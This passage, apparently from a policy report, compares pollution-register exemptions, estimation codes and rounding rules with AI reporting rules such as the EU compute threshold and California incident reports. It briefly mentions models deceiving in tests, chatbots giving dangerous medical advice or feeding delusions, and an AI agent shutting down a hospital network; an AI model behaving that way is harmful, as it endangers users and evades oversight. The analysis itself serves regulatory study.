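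A facility has to add up its waste to know that it qualifies for Form A, so it has already worked out roughly the number that the form omits. It must keep those calculations for three years and show them to EPA on request, but not to its neighbours. The form therefore saves less work than its length suggests, and in the mid-2000s facilities used it for only 54% of the reports that seemed to qualify. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006) suggests that companies may choose the full form to publicize their efforts to prevent pollution or to track their own materials.

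### The 2006 rule and its reversal

That 2006 rule made many more reports eligible for Form A. A facility could use the form for up to 5,000 pounds of a chemical in all kinds of waste if it released no more than 2,000 pounds. EPA also allowed the form for most persistent chemicals, such as lead and mercury but not dioxins, if the facility released none and recycled, burned or treated no more than 500 pounds.

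The proposed version had no separate limit on releases. EPA added the 2,000-pound limit after people objected that communities would lose too much information about their surroundings. The agency also hoped the limit would encourage facilities to recycle waste instead of releasing it.

EPA estimated that the rule would make 11,861 more reports eligible and save industry up to 123,404 hours and $5.9 million a year, or about $500 per report. The newly eligible reports covered 5.7 million pounds of releases, 0.14% of the national total. Supporters said that small businesses needed the relief and that, with less clutter, readers would notice the releases that mattered.

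Opponents cared more about individual plants, which they used the register to follow, than about the national total. A small release of a very toxic chemical can also be more dangerous than a large release of a milder one. EPA received about 5,000 distinct comments, of which GAO counted only about 30 in favour.

GAO concluded that the national percentage did not reflect large local losses. More than 3,500 facilities could stop giving any figures, and states including California, New Jersey and Massachusetts could lose up to a third of their detailed reports. GAO also thought EPA had overstated the savings by using outdated estimates of how long the forms took. Based on newer engineering estimates, the savings would be about 25% lower, at roughly $4.4 million a year. EPA's reporting software had already cut the reporting burden by 15% without removing any information.

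GAO warned that more than 22,000 detailed reports could disappear, almost twice EPA's figure of 11,861. GAO probably counted every report that could move to the short form, including those that could have moved before the rule. EPA had found that about 10,000 of the full forms already being filed seemed to qualify for Form A under the old limits, and adding those to its 11,861 gives nearly 22,000. Even with the lower figure, GAO has the better argument, because Congress created the register to tell people what was being released near them.

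GAO asked EPA to study the costs and benefits again. EPA refused, so GAO suggested that Congress consider reversing the rule. Congress did so in a March 2009 spending law, through a provision that Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* attributes to Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey. The law barred EPA from spending money on the 2006 rule, which no longer had "force or effect", according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In April EPA restored the 500-pound limit and again required full forms for persistent chemicals.

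The looser limits had applied to data for 2006 and 2007, and those years can mislead anyone studying trends. For example, a plant might release 1,500 pounds every year and use Form A whenever it could. If an analyst filled in the missing figures with the new midpoint of 1,000 pounds, the plant's record would show 1,500 pounds in 2005, 1,000 in 2006 and 2007, and 1,500 in 2008. The plant would seem to have cut its pollution by a third and then let it rise again.

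### Why persistent chemicals lost both exemptions

Chemicals break down at very different rates after release. If a plant releases 10 pounds a year, in equal monthly amounts, of a substance that loses half its mass every month, the amount in the environment will always stay below 2 pounds. If the substance doesn't break down, 300 pounds will accumulate in 30 years. Many persistent chemicals also build up in living tissue, so fish can carry far higher concentrations than the water around them.

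In 1999 EPA lowered the reporting thresholds for a group of these substances, the chemicals of special concern, and barred them from both the de minimis exemption and Form A. It was worried about low-level releases and thought Form A gave too little information to analyse them. The one remaining exception is lead in stainless steel, brass or bronze.

A defence law for 2020 added PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals used in products such as firefighting foam and stain-resistant coatings, to the register. Facilities had to report them above 100 pounds, but at first the exemptions still applied. A factory that used 50,000 pounds of a coating containing 0.8% of a non-carcinogenic PFAS handled 400 pounds of the chemical, four times the threshold, but could leave all of it out of its report. With such exemptions in place, a low threshold does little to increase reporting of a chemical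 that companies mostly buy in dilute mixtures.

EPA (2023) closed this gap that October by adding the listed PFAS to the chemicals of special concern. It also stopped suppliers from using the de minimis exemption to avoid telling customers that a product contains any chemical of special concern. Without that change, a factory might have had to count PFAS it didn't know it had. The rule covered 189 PFAS, and the first reports under it were due on 1 July 2025, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Releases Final Rule Increasing PFAS Reporting Under EPCRA* (2023).

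These rules seem not to have changed in the past two years. EPA's January 2026 instructions still class PFAS as chemicals of special concern, and the version of the exemptions regulation current to 5 June 2026 lists no amendment after December 2024.

### Exemptions in the AI rules

AI laws and codes also contain exemptions, for several different reasons.

| Exemption | Main reason | What remains visible |
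|---|---|---|
| California: no frontier model above 10²⁶ operations | Cost to smaller companies | Nothing |
| California: revenue of $500 million or less | Cost | Incident reports to the state, but no regular risk summaries |
| California: deception in a test designed to elicit it | Low harm | Nothing |
| EU Code: model similar to one already judged safe | Low harm | A report, without independent outside evaluation |
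| EU Code: training energy unknown because a supplier withholds data | Supplier's confidentiality | "N/A" and the kind of data missing |
| California: redactions for trade secrets or security | Confidentiality | A description of what was removed and why |

The revenue limit is based on a company's size rather than the danger of its model, but California still requires any developer over the compute limit to report incidents.

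One European cut-off has the same weakness as the de minimis exemption. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The exempt amount therefore grows with the size of the original model. If the original took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could add almost 3 × 10²⁵ without taking on those duties. That is nearly three times the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk.

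California's exclusion for tests is reasonable when a developer sets out to make a model deceive it and succeeds. The pollution register has a similar but narrower exemption for chemicals used in a laboratory under a qualified person's supervision. It does not cover pilot plants or anything done outside the laboratory. California's exclusion doesn't mention where the effects of a model's actions occur. An AI rule could borrow the register's limit on activity outside the laboratory by ending the exclusion as soon as a model's actions affected systems outside the test.

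The EU Code also treats similar models more lightly on the grounds of low harm, but it requires some evidence from the developer. The developer must foresee no materially different risks, find that the new model's scores on simple benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and know of no change likely to make the new model more dangerous. These checks are cheaper but weaker than the outside evaluation they replace. They also depend on which model serves as the reference. If a developer compared each release only with the one before it, ten negligible gains could add up to a large one.

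When a developer can't estimate the energy used in training because a cloud or hardware company withholds critical data, the Code's documentation form lets the developer write "N/A" and name the kind of data it lacks. The pollution register is stricter about missing supplier data. In EPA's example, a factory uses 15,000 pounds of a solvent and knows only that at least 80% of it is some chlorinated hydrocarbon, because the supplier keeps the exact ingredient secret. EPA recommends assuming a maximum of 100% and using the midpoint, 90%. That gives 13,500 pounds, which is over the threshold, so the factory has to report.

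A similar method would work for much of the energy data. A developer that rented 10,000 chips rated at 700 watts for 90 days can calculate that the chips used at most about 15,000 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. The AI Act allows estimates based on computing resources when the energy use is unknown. "N/A" should therefore be rare, because a developer could usually give an upper limit for the chips instead.

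Trade-secret rules differ in how much a company may hide. In the pollution register, a facility can keep a chemical's exact identity secret if it justifies the claim, but must still give a generic name and report the quantities. California lets developers redact their published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The redactions could cover a test score or an estimate of harm. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without giving away the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports to the state are even more private, because California exempts them from its public records law.

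Confidentiality is a much stronger reason to withhold a figure from the public than from a regulator that can protect secrets. An exemption for confidentiality should therefore usually limit only what is published, while the regulator still receives the complete report.

### Small failures that repeat

The argument about persistent chemicals applies to some AI failures and not others. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 conversation out of 100,000, or 0.001%. If people hold 200 million such conversations a week, 2,000 of those conversations will contain dangerous advice. A rule that exempted failures below some small percentage would leave them unreported, just as the 1% cut-off leaves 90,000 pounds of toluene unreported.

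That problem comes from volume, however, and persistence is a separate one. If the developer runs the chatbot on its own servers, it can correct the fault for everyone at once and prevent new cases, so the fault is more like a solvent that evaporates and breaks down. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies already downloaded. Those copies can go on failing for years, just as PFAS remain in groundwater long after a factory stops using them. Weapon instructions that a model has given out are just as hard to take back. Harm can also build up in one person, as when a chatbot encourages the same user's delusions night after night.

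Even for the persistent cases, reporting every small failure separately would be impractical. The pollution register is based on yearly totals. For manufactured items such as metal parts, a plant may round releases to zero only if all similar items together released half a pound or less in the year. A developer could likewise add up all the failures that had the same cause, across every product that used the model.

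There is less reason to exempt small percentages once harm has happened. The law that created the register also requires companies to notify officials of emergency releases of certain hazardous substances. EPA's *Can the de minimis concept be used with Section 304 release reporting?* says the exemption for small percentages does not apply to these notifications, because the substance is already in the environment and may be doing harm. This reasoning fits an AI incident report better than the rules for yearly totals do.

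An AI version of Form A could still be useful for faults that a developer can fix. The developer would name the fault, certify that it had affected fewer than, say, 500 accounts during the year, and keep the count on file. This would add little work, because the developer would need the count anyway to know whether it could use the form. For faults in weights that anyone can download, the developer should have to report the figure itself, with an estimate of how many copies are still in use.

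## Estimated figures and how they are labelled

Nobody can count exactly how many copies of a downloaded model are still running, so a rule that requires this figure must accept an estimate. The US pollution register has accepted estimates since it began. A facility must use readily available data, including monitoring data it already collects to comply with other laws. Where it has no such data, it must make "reasonable estimates". A related provision on waste, the U.S. Code's *Source reduction and recycling data collection*, calls for estimates based on "best engineering judgment".

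When a facility's data are unrepresentative, EPA requires an estimate from the best information available. This would apply, for example, if the facility tested a chimney only on days when the plant ran at half speed. But a facility may not use a calculation or an industry average if it has more accurate data.

The register does not require anyone to install monitoring equipment or take extra measurements. This limits the work of reporting, which EPA already puts at 22 to 36 hours of paperwork per response, but it makes the quality of a figure depend on what other laws require the plant to measure. A power station whose air permit requires a continuous monitor can report a measured release, while a paint shop without such a permit can estimate. If the shop's owners suspect that a measurement would come out high, the register gives them no reason to take one.

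### How a plant arrives at its figure

Suppose a plant buys 40,000 pounds of toluene in a year. Its products contain 31,000 pounds, it ships 6,500 pounds away as waste, and its stock hasn't changed. The missing 2,500 pounds presumably evaporated. This method, a mass balance, needs only purchase and shipping records, but a small error in a large number can badly distort the remainder. If the products contained 31,620 pounds, just 2% more, the plant released only 1,880 pounds, a quarter less than it reported.

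Another plant might multiply the fuel it burns by an emission factor, the average amount of a pollutant that a process releases per unit of fuel or product. EPA and trade associations publish many of these factors, and a plant can also work out its own. With a published factor, the estimated release per ton of fuel is the same for a badly maintained boiler as for a well-maintained one.

For each release, the facility reports a basis of estimate code, which identifies the main method used to make the estimate. The last column of this table lists what each code might mean for an AI developer.

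| Code | How the facility obtained the figure | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Continuous monitoring | Automatic logs of every conversation |
| M2 | Periodic or random monitoring | Staff review of a random sample of conversations |
| C | Mass balance | Accounts with access to a faulty feature, minus those that never used it |
| E1 | Published emission factor | Number of conversations multiplied by a failure rate published for similar models |
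| E2 | Site-specific emission factor | Number of conversations multiplied by a failure rate from the developer's own tests |
| O | Other, such as engineering calculations or judgement | An expert's view of how many users acted on bad advice |

A facility often combines several methods in one total, but it enters only the code for the method behind the largest portion. In EPA's example, 40% of a release comes from periodic tests, 30% from a mass balance and 30% from published factors, so the facility enters M2, the code for periodic tests. A reader who sees only that code can't tell that the facility measured less than half of the release.

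The same rule, which labels a figure by its largest portion, would cause trouble in the case of the medical assistant that gave out wrong doses. Its developer tripled a thirty-day count to cover ninety days, so most of the total was extrapolated and would be labelled that way. But if the logs had covered fifty days, more than half the total would have come from the count, and the developer could have labelled the whole figure as monitored.

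EPA is stricter about what qualifies as monitoring. The facility must have measured the chemical in the waste itself. If it measures the chemical before a treatment unit and then applies an estimated removal rate, it has to label the result "other". If 10,000 pounds enter the unit, the plant releases 100 pounds at 99% removal and 200 pounds at 98%, so a plant that assumes 99% when the true rate is 98% would report half of what it released. A developer that counts harmful requests exactly and then assumes that its filter blocks 99% of them could underestimate how many get through in the same way.

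The European register's 2006 rules use three labels: measured, calculated and estimated. "Calculated" covers emission factors and mass balances, while "estimated" covers expert guesses and other methods without a recognised standard. Operators must also name the method used for measured and calculated releases. These labels separate a guess from a standard calculation, whereas EPA's "other" code can cover either. But "measured" alone doesn't distinguish year-round monitoring from testing on two afternoons.

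These rules are due to change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1244* (2024), which set up the new Industrial Emissions Portal, applies from 1 January 2028. A committee of national representatives approved a draft decision on the reporting format in June 2026, according to Europalov (2026), a Norwegian site that tracks EU law.

Neither register requires operators to state how far off their figures might be. A mass balance would be coded C whether it was accurate to within 5% or off by half.

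### A 30% margin for training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) seem to contain the most exact rule on estimates in AI regulation. The rule covers the training compute that a provider compares with the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A provider may estimate its compute by any method, as long as it judges the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. The Commission also expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

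The Commission allows this margin partly because a provider may have to make its estimate before training finishes. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines. In April 2026, its Danish download page for them, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), listed no later version. The official text is available in all 24 EU languages. The AI Office has also published answers to common questions, including some about compute thresholds, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

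The standard is the provider's "best judgement", so a provider whose estimate turns out to be off by 50% has not necessarily failed to follow the guidelines. It would probably have to show that its judgement was sound at the time, and its documentation would be the main evidence.

The guidelines describe two methods. In the first, the provider multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

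Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 chips for 50 days. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation averages 40%. Fifty days is 4.32 million seconds, so the calculation is:

5,000 × 4,320,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 8.64 × 10²⁴

The estimate is about 8.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. But the 30% margin runs from 6.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the true amount could be above or below the threshold.

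A developer can find the number of chips and days in its own records or cloud bills, but utilisation is harder to establish. In one example, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If utilisation were only 35%, the true amount would be 30% lower, and that error alone would use up the entire margin.

The second method is based on the model's design. For some large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). If the model in the example had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the result would be:

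6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 8.4 × 10²⁴

This is within 3% of the hardware estimate. A regulator could usefully ask for both estimates, since a large gap would suggest a mistake in one of them.

Both methods can miss computing that the provider should count. Under the guidelines, the total includes the computing used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one.

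A 30% margin for errors does not determine which operations belong in the total. If the developer in the example had also used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to generate private synthetic data, its total would be 1.06 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. If the data were publicly accessible, it could leave those operations out and report 8.6 × 10²⁴. The exclusion for parent models could make a bigger difference, because a parent may have taken many times more computing than the model it helped to train.

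### When the threshold lies inside the margin

Any estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ leaves the same doubt, because adding 30% to the lower figure or subtracting 30% from the higher one gives about 10²⁵. For the cluster of 5,000 chips, this range covers training runs of about 45 to 83 days. The paragraph that allows the margin doesn't specify which figure within it to compare with the threshold.

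A regulator could apply the threshold to the central estimate, in which case a developer reporting 8.6 × 10²⁴ would not have to notify anyone. It could apply the threshold to the upper bound, 1.1 × 10²⁵, and require notice. Or it could require notice when the developer's evidence as a whole gives it a reasonable belief that the model is over the threshold.

To compare these rules, suppose 100 developers each estimate 8.6 × 10²⁴, with the true amounts spread evenly across the margin. About 24 of the models would be over the threshold. Suppose also that 30 of the developers have electricity records suggesting that their chips were used more heavily than they had assumed, and that 20 of those 30 have models over the threshold.

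| Rule | Developers that notify | Missed reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Upper bound | 100 | 0 | 76 |
| Reasonable belief | 30 | 4 | 10 |

The reasonable-belief rule does well here only because the invented electricity records are informative. A developer with only the estimate would have to decide whether a 24% chance is enough for a reasonable belief, and the rule would give the same answer as one of the other two. It is also the hardest of the three to enforce, because the authority has to show what the developer had reason to think.

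Using the upper bound gives developers a reason to measure carefully. A developer that can show its estimate is accurate to within 10% has an upper bound of 9.5 × 10²⁴ and doesn't have to notify. But it also gives developers a reason to claim a narrower margin than their data support. Using the central estimate is simpler, but in this example it would miss every model that is over the threshold.

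Whether to notify depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the chance that a model is over the threshold, M the harm from a missed report and F the harm from a false alarm. Notifying is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If p is 24%, this means a missed report must do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a false alarm.

False alarms about compute could be expensive, because a provider whose model counts as a systemic risk must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A lighter duty would avoid most of that cost. A developer whose margin of error includes the threshold could tell the AI Office, which could ask for the developer's electricity records before deciding whether the full duties apply.

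### Casualties near a legal trigger

An estimated range of deaths and injuries can also fall on both sides of a threshold. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a hospital network, and the agent shuts the network down without meaningful human oversight. The developer keeps control of its model and property damage is slight, so California requires a report only if the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The developer estimates 35 deaths and serious injuries from delayed operations and diverted ambulances, with a range of 20 to 70.

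The developer would not report if the rule used the central estimate of 35, but it would if the rule used the upper bound of 70. Under a reasonable-belief rule, whether it reported would depend on what else it knew, such as whether the largest hospital had sent in its figures yet.

Using the upper bound seems best in this case. An unnecessary report takes the developer some hours of work and gives officials something extra to read, while a missed one could leave the state unaware of a mass-casualty attack. Even if the chance of more than 50 casualties were only 10%, reporting would be the better choice as long as a missed report did more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easy to believe for an attack on a hospital.

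An upper-bound rule needs a limit, because almost any accident could conceivably hurt 51 people. The law could specify the top of a 90% interval, for example. A developer would rarely have enough data in the first days to calculate such an interval properly, but it could state its assumptions, and better figures would follow.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act already requires less certainty when the harm is worse. A provider normally has to report once it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, a suspicion is enough, and the final deadline is 10 days instead of 15. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 similarly started the reporting deadline once a developer had facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. These provisions concern whether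 an incident happened and what caused it, but lawmakers could apply the same standards to the number of casualties.

### Known, estimated or unknown

In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues proposed a simpler labelling scheme for incident reports, in which reporters would mark information as known, estimated or unknown. For the first report, they would be asked only for what they could reasonably provide at that stage, including the core types of harm, approximate figures for that harm and suspected causes. They could provide detailed technical information and a full analysis of the causes later.

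Their sample form attaches the label to six entries: the dates when the incident started, came to light and ended, the number of users affected, the number of other people affected, and the economic damage. The dates have an asterisk, which apparently means they are compulsory, but the harm figures do not. The researchers recognise that the number of people harmed may be hard to assess early on, but making the entry optional weakens their plan to collect approximate figures first. A reporter who finds the number embarrassing could leave it blank without ticking "unknown". A required tick would take the reporter a few seconds and would show the authority that they had considered the question.

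In the medical assistant case, the developer would have entered 7,311 people and ticked "estimated", so nobody would have mistaken the figure for a count. But "estimated" would apply equally to a figure based on a careful sample of 10,000 conversations and to one employee's guess. "Known" is not much clearer, since it could mean that the developer counted people in its logs or that it copied a customer's figure. A conscientious reporter could explain the method in the form's space for additional detail, but a short list of codes like EPA's would get that information from everyone.

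The pollution register does not let a facility report a release as "unknown", so a facility without data has to estimate. That rule would be too strict for an AI developer on the first day of an incident, when it may have no idea how many people a fault has reached. By the final report, "unknown" should be rare for figures that the developer could estimate from its own records, such as the number of accounts that used a feature. It may still be the only honest answer for harm that the developer could not observe.

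The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems also asks for three dates, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them. The end date, for example, could be when the developer repairs the system or when the harm stops. It is also unclear whether a month and year are enough when nobody knows the day. Sidhu and colleagues' own form defines the end as the date on which the system returned to normal. This gives everyone the same definition, although people may still be suffering after that date. The voluntary EU Code of Practice accepts a best approximation when the exact dates are unclear.

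The forms also differ on whose harm to record. Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission's draft form focuses narrowly on users. If a doctor uses a faulty diagnostic system, the doctor is the user, but the patient gets the wrong treatment. The researchers' form has a separate entry for people who weren't users.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. These cover which groups an incident affected, such as children, businesses or trade unions, and whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. They describe an incident more fully than the Commission's form does, but a tick beside "children" doesn't show whether the incident affected three children or 3,000, or how the reporter arrived at the number. For a figure near a legal threshold, the Sidhu label and a note on the method would be more useful than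 another category.

### The convenient estimate

One objection to accepting estimates is that companies will choose convenient ones, which they can do without lying. Suppose the cluster of 5,000 chips runs for 60 days instead of 50. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, which is over the European threshold, and 9.8 × 10²⁴ at 38%, which is just under it. An engineer might be able to defend either assumption, and the two totals are well within 30% of each other. A factory manager can make a similar choice between two published emission factors. Only an outside check can show how often companies choose the convenient figure.

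Refusing to accept estimates would make matters worse, because companies would leave out any harm that nobody had counted, and those that kept the poorest records would have the least to report.

EPA bans the use of averages when better data exist, so a plant can't ignore its own measurements, but it can still avoid taking any. An AI authority could require measurement of the few quantities that determine whether a legal threshold is met. For example, it could require a developer planning a training run near 10²⁵ operations to record its chips' utilisation throughout, which would cost little compared with the run. Better measurement of harm to people would be much harder to require, because the developer would often need records from hospitals or from its customers.

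The authority could also make the developer choose its method before training starts, when the developer doesn't yet know which assumption will be convenient. If the developer later changed the method, it would have to report the results of both methods. For example, a company that lowered its utilisation figure from 40% to 38% would have to show the AI Office both totals and explain the difference.

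## Ranges, rounding and required precision

The developer that lowered its utilisation figure from 40% to 38% had two totals to show the AI Office, 1.04 × 10²⁵ and 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Rounded to one significant figure, both are 1 × 10²⁵, so a reader can't see the effect of the change of method. Rounded to two, they are 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 9.8 × 10²⁴, and only the second is clearly below the European threshold. A rule about digits or ranges therefore affects which differences a reader can see, even when everyone reports honestly.

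### Letters for small releases

A plant that releases less than 1,000 pounds of an ordinary chemical can enter a letter on its TRI form instead of a number. EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) lists three of these range codes and warns that some public data tools will display the midpoint of the range instead.

| Code | Release in the year | Figure displayed | How far off it can be |
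|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 lb | 5 lb | From 5 times the true amount to half of it |
| B | 11 to 499 lb | 250 lb | From 23 times the true amount to half of it |
| C | 500 to 999 lb | 750 lb | From 1.5 times the true amount to three-quarters of it |

Code B appears as 250 pounds. Its exact midpoint is 255, but the difference hardly matters in a band that wide. The codes are optional, so two plants that each released 30 pounds may appear as 30 and 250. For releases of 1,000 pounds or more, every plant must give an estimate.

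For those estimates, EPA generally expects no more than two significant figures, so a plant that calculates 2,437 pounds can report 2,400. This rounding changes a number by 5% at most (1,049 becomes 1,000), and by much less when the first digit is high. But EPA wants a more precise amount if the plant's data support it. A monitor accurate to within 1% would justify reporting 2,440 pounds, while a mass balance that could be off by 25% barely justifies the first digit.

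### Totals and trends

If 100 plants enter code B for the same chemical, together they released between 1,100 and 49,900 pounds. A tool that substitutes midpoints shows 25,000 pounds, but the true total could be as little as about 4% of that or almost twice as much.

Whether 25,000 pounds is a good guess depends on where the plants' releases fall within the band. If they are spread evenly between 11 and 499 pounds, most of the errors cancel, and the true total has a 95% chance of lying within about 2,800 pounds of 25,500. But if 80 of the plants released 30 pounds each and the other 20 released 300 each, the true total is 8,400 pounds, and the displayed figure is about three times that. Adding more plants with the same pattern wouldn't help, because the midpoint would overstate their releases by the same proportion.

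Plants can also choose when to use a code. A plant that released 450 pounds looks cleaner if it reports code B, while one that released 40 pounds looks dirtier. If only plants in the upper half of the band used the code, 100 of them would have released roughly 37,500 pounds, and the displayed total of 25,000 would be a third too low. Readers can't tell from the codes whether this happens.

Trends suffer more than totals do. These are five invented plants, each over two years:

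| Actual release | Real change | Displayed release | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 lb, then 20 lb | Down 96% | 250, then 250 | None |
| 20 lb, then 480 lb | 24 times higher | 250, then 250 | None |
| 505 lb, then 495 lb | Down 2% | 750, then 250 | Down 67% |
| 990 lb, then 1,010 lb | Up 2% | 750, then 1,000 | Up 33% |
| 30 lb both years, but the plant switches from a number to a code | None | 30, then 250 | 8 times higher |

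Ranges can hide an industry-wide improvement in the same way. If all 100 plants in band B cut their releases by 30%, only those that started below 16 pounds would move to band A, so the reported total would hardly change.

EPA also substitutes zeros for empty number fields in the files that researchers download, so that spreadsheets can add the fields up, according to its *Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Basic Data Files Documentation* (2024). A zero may therefore mean that the plant released half a pound or less, that it had no way of releasing the chemical to water, or that somebody left a box blank on an old paper form. The plant may also have filed Form A, in which case it could have released up to 500 pounds.

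These files therefore omit the 250 pounds that, according to GAO, EPA once entered for each Form A. A separate column gives the form type, so a careful analyst can find these zeros, but someone who only adds up the release column will miss them.

### Why persistent chemicals need a number

In 1999, EPA ended range reporting for releases and off-site transfers of persistent chemicals. It also barred these chemicals from the de minimis exemption and Form A. The agency reasoned in its *Fact Sheet on EPCRA Section 313 Rulemaking* that communities should know about even relatively small releases of them.

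The codes would also be too coarse for these amounts. Suppose a plant handles 60 pounds of mercury in a year, six times the reporting threshold, and releases 12. It could enter code B under the ordinary rules, and a data tool would then show a release of 250 pounds, more than four times as much mercury as the plant handled.

For most persistent chemicals, plants instead report any amount above 0.1 pounds if their data are good enough. They report dioxins in grams, with up to seven digits after the decimal point.

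Even for persistent chemicals, EPA still accepts bands for one figure, the largest amount on site at any time during the year. These bands mostly rise by factors of ten, and dioxins have their own set in grams. Broad bands do less harm here because a fire service preparing for an accident needs to know whether a site holds 500 pounds or 500,000, and it can learn that from a tenfold band.

The 2023 rule on PFAS extended the ban on release codes to those chemicals. By the 2025 reporting year, the ban covered 205 of them, according to EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Advanced Concepts* (2026). EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023) gives the purpose as capturing "more specific information". It also records that EPA received 89 reports on 43 chemicals in the first year of PFAS reporting, or about two per chemical. With so few reports,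 errors have almost no chance to cancel, so entering one release as 250 instead of 15 could badly distort a chemical's national total.

### One model, several levels of detail

European rules on general-purpose AI models set the precision of a figure according to who receives it. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, has separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", the companies that build products on someone else's model. The AI Act also requires a public summary of the training data.

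The cluster of 5,000 chips can show how this works. Suppose its 50-day run produced a model with 70 billion parameters from 20 trillion tokens of text, using 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip drew 700 watts, the chips used 4,200 megawatt-hours. At the minimum precision that the rules require, each recipient would see the following:

| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
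|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50 to 100 billion | 50 to 100 billion | Nothing |
| Training text, in tokens | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | Only the public figure | More than 10 trillion |
| Training time | 5 × 10¹ days; 3 × 10⁵ chip-days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training compute, in operations | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training energy, in megawatt-hours | 4.2 × 10³ | 4.2 × 10³ | Nothing | Nothing |

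The provider must also tell both kinds of authority how much computation is needed for a standard task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and state the amount to at least two significant figures.

Downstream providers should receive the information in their column without having to ask. The authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect whatever the AI Office or national authorities receive.

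EPA tells plants that two significant figures are usually enough, while the European form requires at least two, however rough the estimate. Since the Commission accepts a 30% margin on compute, the second digit of 8.6 × 10²⁴ may carry no information.

The entry for national authorities in the compute row is ambiguous because the form requires an "order of magnitude" without defining it. If the provider keeps only the power of ten, 8.6 × 10²⁴ becomes 10²⁴. If the provider rounds to the nearest power of ten, it becomes 10²⁵. The first method works well with the European threshold, since any model reported as 10²⁵ or more has reached it. Under the second, a model with a third of the threshold compute would also be reported as 10²⁵. The form could remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence that specifies the method.

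Rounding causes a different problem for the AI Office. The cluster ran for 250,000 chip-days, and a provider that rounds this up to one significant figure reports 3 × 10⁵. If an official then checks the compute figure using the rounded number, the result is:

300,000 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 1.04 × 10²⁵

This figure is 20% above the reported total and over the threshold, although the provider did nothing wrong. Reporting chip-days to two significant figures would remove the discrepancy without extra work for the provider, which must know the number of chips and days anyway.

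The energy row shows how hard it is to keep a number vague when a related number is exact. A national authority that receives a figure of 4,200 megawatt-hours can divide it by 700 watts per chip to get 6 million chip-hours. If it then assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip at 40% utilisation, it gets 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, the same figure that the AI Office has. The authority would need to know or guess the type of chip, and the energy figure may include cooling. But the provider must also tell the authority how it estimated its energy and compute, and that explanation could easily include these details.

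The coarser figures may be adequate for most of the work of national authorities, which mainly supervise high-risk products. Someone checking a hiring tool, for example, has little use for the second digit of a parameter count. Protecting trade secrets is a less convincing reason to give these authorities coarser figures, because the same confidentiality rules bind them and the AI Office. However, there are many national authorities, and each extra copy of a secret adds some risk of a leak.

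The eight size bands, which run from 1 to 500 million parameters up to more than a trillion, also have a small flaw. Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so a model with exactly 15 billion parameters fits both "5B to 15B" and "15B to 50B". EPA avoids this by ending one band at 499 and starting the next at 500.

### Three boxes for the public

The public bands for training data are much wider. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers three boxes for each kind of data:

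| Data | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
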